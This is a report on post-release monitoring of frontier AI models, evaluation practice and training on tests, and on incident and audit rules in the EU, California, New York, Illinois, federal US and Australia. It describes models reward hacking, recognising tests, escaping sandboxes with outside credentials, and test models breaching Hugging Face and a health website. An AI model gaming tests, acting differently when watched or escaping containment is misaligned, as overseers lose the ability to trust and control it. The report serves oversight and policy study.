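# Monitoring advanced AI after release, and which safety tests developers may train on

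## How advanced AI models are trained, tested and released

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous abilities and bad conduct before releasing them. Each test covers only one version of a model under test conditions. After release, the developer keeps changing the model and people use it in ways that no tester tried, so regulators have begun asking developers to keep monitoring their models and to test them again. Anyone writing such a rule must decide what developers have to monitor after release and which safety tests they may see in advance and train on. The choice of tests matters because a model trained on a test can learn to pass it without acquiring the quality its designers wanted to measure.

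An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Developers may see and train on the content of a disclosed evaluation, but they neither see nor train on the items in a withheld (or held-out) evaluation. How much this difference matters depends on when in a model's development the testing happens.

### From raw data to a product

An advanced AI model is a neural network, a very large program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training means adjusting the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages, which overlap in practice.

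Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run this material through the network in batches, adjusting the weights a little with each one until the model has learned its patterns. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little ability to act as a useful assistant.

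In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, such as well-written answers or a large set of radiological images. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring process rewards some and penalises others. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Testing is therefore part of making the model as well as a check at the end, and a regulator who decides which tests may be used in training is intervening in an existing development process.

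The public rarely gets a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. Much of the difference between a model and a product is in the safeguards. In its second update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes safeguards trained into a model's weights from the classifiers, filters and monitors that the developer adds when it puts the model to use.

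Two products can share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, a less capable model answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The filters can also change between versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before. Testing the underlying model alone could not show whether that claim is true.

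Developers often release models in steps. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request and to allow for capability assessments, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Most leading developers keep their models' weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Users can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

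After release, developers fine-tune the model further, connect it to new tools or replace it with a successor under nearly the same name. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. Thorough testing is hard to complete at that pace. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that its light automated checks take one to two weeks, including the report, and that its deepest assessments, which involve expert attackers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, take several weeks.

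Often one company trains a model and another offers it to customers. A shop or a bank, for example, may run its own chatbot on a model that it rents from a developer. This business, the deployer, knows who its customers are and what they ask for, but it usually cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. The developer knows the model but may see little of the setting in which it is used. A monitoring rule that binds only one of the two companies will therefore miss information that the other has. Kumari reported in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026) that India's central bank allows banks that cannot examine a bought-in model to check it by other means, such as testing its outputs against set benchmarks, but holds them accountable for the outcomes.

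### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do when testers make it try. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, counts how many of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Help Net Security reports a score of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Software companies can use this skill to fix bugs, but attackers can use it too, so a higher score means there is more potential misuse for the safeguards to prevent. Developers use such results to decide how much protection a model needs. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and releases it with expanded biological safeguards.

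A model's capability score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training that testers use to bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. Another team left the model's weights unchanged but gave it better scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It then exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a capability evaluation can only set a lower bound, since nobody can show that a better set-up would not have raised the score. The AI Security Institute is less categorical and calls it an open scientific question how much of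 a model's ability testers can reach. On either view, a model may become more dangerous after release without any action by its developer, if someone outside finds a better way to use it.

A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted, for example whether it deceives or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios (more than fifty), compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A lower score is better because it counts misconduct.

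A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and access limits hold up against misuse. In one simple version, testers send a model improper requests and measure the share of replies that are harmless. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on this measure, mainly on requests about illegal substances. A high score is a good sign, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect one, so Anthropic also measures how often the model refuses innocent requests. Opus 5.5 rarely refused them.

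A developer eager to release a model therefore benefits from a low score on dangerous capabilities and a high score on safeguards. A regulator has to check whether the developer put too little effort into the capability test or trained the model too much for the safeguard test.

Test results also depend on the model's version and which safeguards are on. Testers switch the safeguards off to find the limit of a model's ability, but they need every filter in place to find out whether the product resists misuse. The tested version may differ from the released one. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A result reported without the version and configuration is weak evidence about the product customers use.

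### Exercises, mock exams and the final paper

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three sets. Training data change the model's weights, validation data help the developer choose among versions of the model, and test data give the final measurement. The sets are like a school's exercises, mock exam and final exam. Pupils learn from the exercises, teachers use the mock to decide which teaching method to keep, and the final exam shows what the pupils can do, provided that nobody has seen it in advance.

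Test questions become a less reliable measure once they are used to choose between methods. If a school tries ten teaching methods and keeps the one with the best mock exam results, those results will be partly luck, and the school can find out how much only by setting fresh questions. Testers face the same problem with elicitation, which means working out how to get the best performance from a model. The AI Security Institute does this on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same set for both would overstate the model's ability.

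Training against an evaluation means using its items, close copies of them or its scores to change a model's weights. Selecting on an evaluation means using its results only to choose among finished models or training methods. Both practices can make a passing result less informative, though not to the same degree.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because pretraining data covers much of the internet, where published tests and discussions of them are easy to find. A contaminated model may score well by recalling answers instead of using the skill being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination as one reason common capability evaluations are a poor guide to real-world performance.

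Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. AI models can show this effect within a single task by exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The testing start-up Gray Swan found reward hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

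Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it then behaves differently. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox result may therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both.

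### Use inside the company

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it is too late to start monitoring a model when customers get access, which is when a rule about monitoring "after release" would naturally begin to apply. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about, and a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend can do damage while they use it internally. Even a good test just before public release comes after these dangers have begun.

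In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards and on systems that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule that took effect on release would never have applied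 to that model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questions whether Europe's reporting rules would cover such a model either.

OpenAI had given these models hacking tasks and lowered their safeguards, so the incident is better evidence of weak containment than of how models behave in ordinary office work. But developers are also using models more for ordinary internal work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) define internal use as a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations. They observe that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and parts of AI research. Outside testers have mostly worked through an external interface that does not show what permissions a model has inside the company or who reviews its actions.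 Internal models may also be more advanced than those on sale. Thezvi cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and notes that the figure refers to an internal model other than the one behind Mythos 5.2.

Bringing internal use under a mandate has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working on a developer's premises will come across trade secrets and take up staff time, and METR concedes that openness about unreleased models sometimes conflicts with security. METR would keep testing before release, but recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before the developer's own staff use a model widely. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. In November the company said it wanted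 a 14-day wait before newly trained models help to build their successors, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, which cites CNN. Two weeks is long enough for the light automated checks that the AI Security Institute describes, but not for its deepest checks.

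## What the law already requires after a model is released

Developers of advanced AI models already have legal duties after release in the European Union and California, and will in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The state laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report incidents. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements. Australia has announced a mandatory regime but has not yet published a bill.

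### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and serve as the base for other companies' products. A high-risk system is a product for a sensitive use, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. If a software company builds a credit-scoring product on a model it rents from a developer, the developer has to follow the rules for models and the software company has to follow the rules for high-risk systems. Trade reports often confuse the two sets of rules, which matters because the monitoring duties for models are in force, while the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems.

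Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, protect the model against theft and attack, and track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

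The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A near miss does not meet this definition.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

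These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for refusing to give the AI Office access to a model.

How far the Act applies before release is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which could cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

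### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how a developer should monitor a model or how many days it has to report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in these details in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show this by other means. Most of the large Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

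Signatories agree to monitor a model after release and to use what they learn to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and analysis of usage logs that protects users' privacy. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with few safeguards. The code makes an exception for models that are at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

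For each model, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. For instance, further training, new tools or a larger computing budget might have made the model more capable, or customers might have begun to use it in new ways. A signatory's most capable models generally need an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

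The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

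The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category matters for advanced models because it covers some events in which nobody is hurt. It also covers a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

### High-risk systems in the EU

For high-risk systems, Article 72 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Much of the data has to come from deployers, so the Act requires them to watch how the system works, warn the provider about risks and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 55 places no equivalent duty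 on businesses that rent a general-purpose model.

Article 73 gives providers up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. They report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. Before informing it, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Fines for breaking a provider's main duties can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

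An amending law of 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Until December 2027, the provider of a faulty credit-scoring system has no duty to report under Article 73, although the developer of the underlying model may have to report under Article 55.

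### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a new company with a very capable model but little revenue would be exempt from them.

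A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

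The law does not require anyone to monitor how customers use a model. What happens after release depends largely on the developer's own framework, which must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework. This gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

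Developers have fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke deception. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone could easily fall outside this narrow definition.

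*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the basic approach of California's SB 53. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it, so that later laws can be based on better information. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

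On this account, SB 53 is mainly a way to produce evidence, and it will produce little if the frameworks stay general and few events qualify as incidents.

### Outside checks in California, New York and Illinois

California has since passed a second law on outside verification, SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents it as the first framework of its kind in the country. But the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

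SB 813 creates a public mark of competence for AI auditors. To earn it, an auditor must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation", which would include models already in use. It must also have enough technical staff, manage its conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies it assesses. The agency can suspend auditors who misrepresent themselves or neglect their own cybersecurity. Developers have some incentive to hire a recognised verifier, because a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

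New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for supervision.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. The state's emergency management agency will administer the law, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, according to the software company Airia.

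Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to submit their compliance programmes to an independent auditor, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send it to the agency and the attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

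Auditors check whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits need not involve testing a model. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without assessing whether those tests were any good. The audit could still expose a company that skipped its tests or reported them selectively, which an outsider reading a transparency report could not easily detect.

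Federal rules could eventually replace parts of the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure that lets the state accept compliance with federal requirements at least as strict as its own. Those requirements would have to cover risk mitigation and independent audits as well as incident reports. According to Wilson Sonsini, the equivalent provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

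### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

In late September 2026, an executive order required US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, without changing the technology's legal definition, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports. The government's main centre for testing advanced models, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has accordingly changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

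The centre's tasks, listed on NIST's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and help with voluntary standards. The evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page lists no power to demand a model or penalise a developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

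The centre's work extends beyond release. The agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 provided for access to major new models before and after they became public. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights were already available for download. But the public may learn little from such assessments. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its reports on models. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

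The government can still block a model by other legal means, as the Commerce Department did in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Developers could therefore face severe federal intervention without knowing in advance which test result would trigger it.

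An executive order of June 2026 may make the criteria somewhat clearer, at least for hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. The review happens before release, so it does not cover changes a developer makes later.

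OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Its standards are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding". In the one-page document, the companies promise "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also promise to work to prevent their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A federal task force created in October has 120 days to make recommendations and will review how AI companies report breaches.

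The most detailed federal text on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is also voluntary. It comes from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models with tools that let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so an agent that sent unauthorised messages to outsiders or made an unauthorised payment could qualify.

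National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. It also has a category for near misses, which are events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

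According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information on both incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The guidance covers many events that California's definition leaves out, but it sets no penalty for companies that don't report.

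### Australia's proposed law

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for all "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. The announcement followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website. A new regulator would enforce the law with "significant penalties".

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents to the government. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards as the technology changes. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, incidents would include "misaligned behavior",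 meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This could cover events that the EU's definition excludes because they caused no serious harm.

The government has not published a draft bill, a starting date, the size of the penalties or a test for which models count as frontier AI, and it has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. In an earlier report on the wider package of AI standards, Information Age expected legislation to reach parliament in early 2027. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Separately, a government review has suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

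A parliamentary committee has since made more specific proposals, which have no legal force. Its final report recommends clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on its mandatory disclosures about potential unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently. This might encourage companies to report early.

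### Rules on training against tests

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule on training against tests. Signatories are expected to run scientifically sound evaluations, and the code includes keeping test data out of training as one example of good practice, but does not ban training on it. To follow this practice, a developer can separate its training and test data and filter out files marked with "canary strings", which are distinctive lines of text that test designers add for this purpose. The code does not settle whether a developer may train on close copies of a test or use the results to choose between versions of a model. It also has no general requirement for outsiders to keep test items secret from the developer.

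For high-risk systems, the AI Act distinguishes validation data from testing data, which it defines as data for an "independent evaluation" of the finished system. The definitions assume that the provider will keep the two apart, but the provider may write and hold the test itself. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to show its tests to a developer, and it does not address whether the developer may train on them afterwards.

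SB 53 has no rule on either question, and law firms' summaries of the New York and Illinois Acts mention none. State law could still have an indirect effect. If a large developer in California promised in its framework never to train on withheld evaluations, breaking that promise would be a violation with a fine of up to $1 million. Without such a promise, training on those evaluations would not by itself break the law.

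SB 813 does not mention training on tests either. A verifier must tell the state which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods. It may redact the summary to protect trade secrets or public safety, which might let it keep a test's content confidential. But the statute does not require the verifier to keep test items from the developer.

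The federal government is building tests that developers may be unable to see. The June order provides for classified benchmarks, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST launched a programme in July to measure models' performance on "sequestered" data, which it keeps apart for testing. Neither the order nor the Accord is known to restrict how developers use test material they already have. Australia's list of proposed duties does not mention such use. Evaluators with employee-like access could in principle search a company's training data for test items, if the eventual law gave them that task.

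The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties relevant after release | Deadline for incident reports | Who may test or audit | Maximum penalty | Training on tests and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models (presumed above 10²⁵ calculations) | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, track incidents; signatories of the code also monitor use | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and experts it appoints; outside evaluators under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code recommends keeping test data out of training; no general secrecy rule |
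| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, with supporting duties for deployers | Monitor performance throughout the system's life | 2 to 15 days | Provider; national authorities can investigate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Separate definition of test data; no secrecy rule |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Follow and update own framework; report on substantially modified models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Developer; must disclose the role of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation | No rule |
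| California, SB 813 | No developer; verifiers may apply for recognition | None for developers | None | Recognised verifiers, if a developer hires one | None for developers | No rule; verifiers may redact reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53, plus registration | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in published summaries |
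| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53, plus an annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours, according to Airia | Independent auditor, for compliance | Civil penalties, sought by the attorney general | None in published summaries |
| US federal government | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Audits and reviews under the Accord; incident practices | None for voluntary reports | CAISSI by agreement; outside auditors under the Accord | None | Classified and sequestered tests; no known rule on training |
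| Australia (proposed) | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Manage risks, maintain security, allow evaluation | "Rapidly", with no figure yet | AI Safety Institute | "Significant penalties", with no figure yet | Not among the announced duties |

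## What to monitor and how much data it takes

Existing laws give little guidance on which measurements a developer should collect after release, or how many conversations it has to review. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a survey that divides monitoring into six categories and lists the obstacles in each. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with officials, companies and academics. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The survey records what practitioners find difficult, but does not measure how well any method works.

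### Six things to monitor

**Functionality** monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended. A developer could run the same tasks on the live product every day and track the success rate alongside users' complaints. The main obstacle is that real conversations have no answer key. Rao and colleagues report that labels for whether an answer was right are often late, expensive or unavailable, and that practitioners lack agreed baselines for measuring a decline.

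Anthropic has run into this problem. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes that each affected different users at different times. The model's weights had not changed, so testing the model on its own would probably have found nothing wrong.

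**Operational** monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently, usually by measuring minutes of downtime. A safety regulator might find it more useful to track the share of requests that reached the model while a safety filter was off or failing. But a large service runs on many machines, each with its own logs, so engineers struggle to piece together what happened to a single request.

**Human factors** monitoring covers how people use a system and respond to it. A developer could measure how often people give the system work with serious consequences and whether they change its output before using it. Researchers at Stanford have done this with roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that over half involved work that affected others or was hard to undo, and that people usually adapted Claude's output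 instead of using it word for word. But developers often don't know who their users are or what they intend. Workshop participants said people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

**Security** monitoring covers attacks and misuse. Possible signals include confirmed cases of misuse per million conversations and attempts by AI agents to use files or passwords without permission. Deception is the obstacle specific to this category, because a model may behave well when it recognises that someone is monitoring it. Records of which files an agent opened are therefore better evidence than the agent's own account of its work.

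**Compliance** monitoring checks whether the system and its users follow the law and the developer's terms. A developer could report the rate of violations and how quickly it acts on them. Participants said many organisations don't look for violations, even though customers can fine-tune some models to produce material such as images of child sexual abuse. The rules differ between countries and keep changing.

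**Large-scale impact** monitoring covers effects on society. One signal is the volume of use by industry, which could show, for example, that most large employers screen job applicants with the same model. Researchers have no settled measures of benefit to people, and incident reports miss small harms spread across many people. If a hiring tool slightly favours one group, perhaps no single rejection will look strange enough to report.

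### Who holds the evidence

No single company can collect all these signals. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer, the host that runs the model on its servers, the application provider that builds a product on it, and the product's users. One company can have several roles. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and provides the application, whereas the French developer Mistral has offered a model through Microsoft's servers. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds the people affected by a system, who may never have used it.

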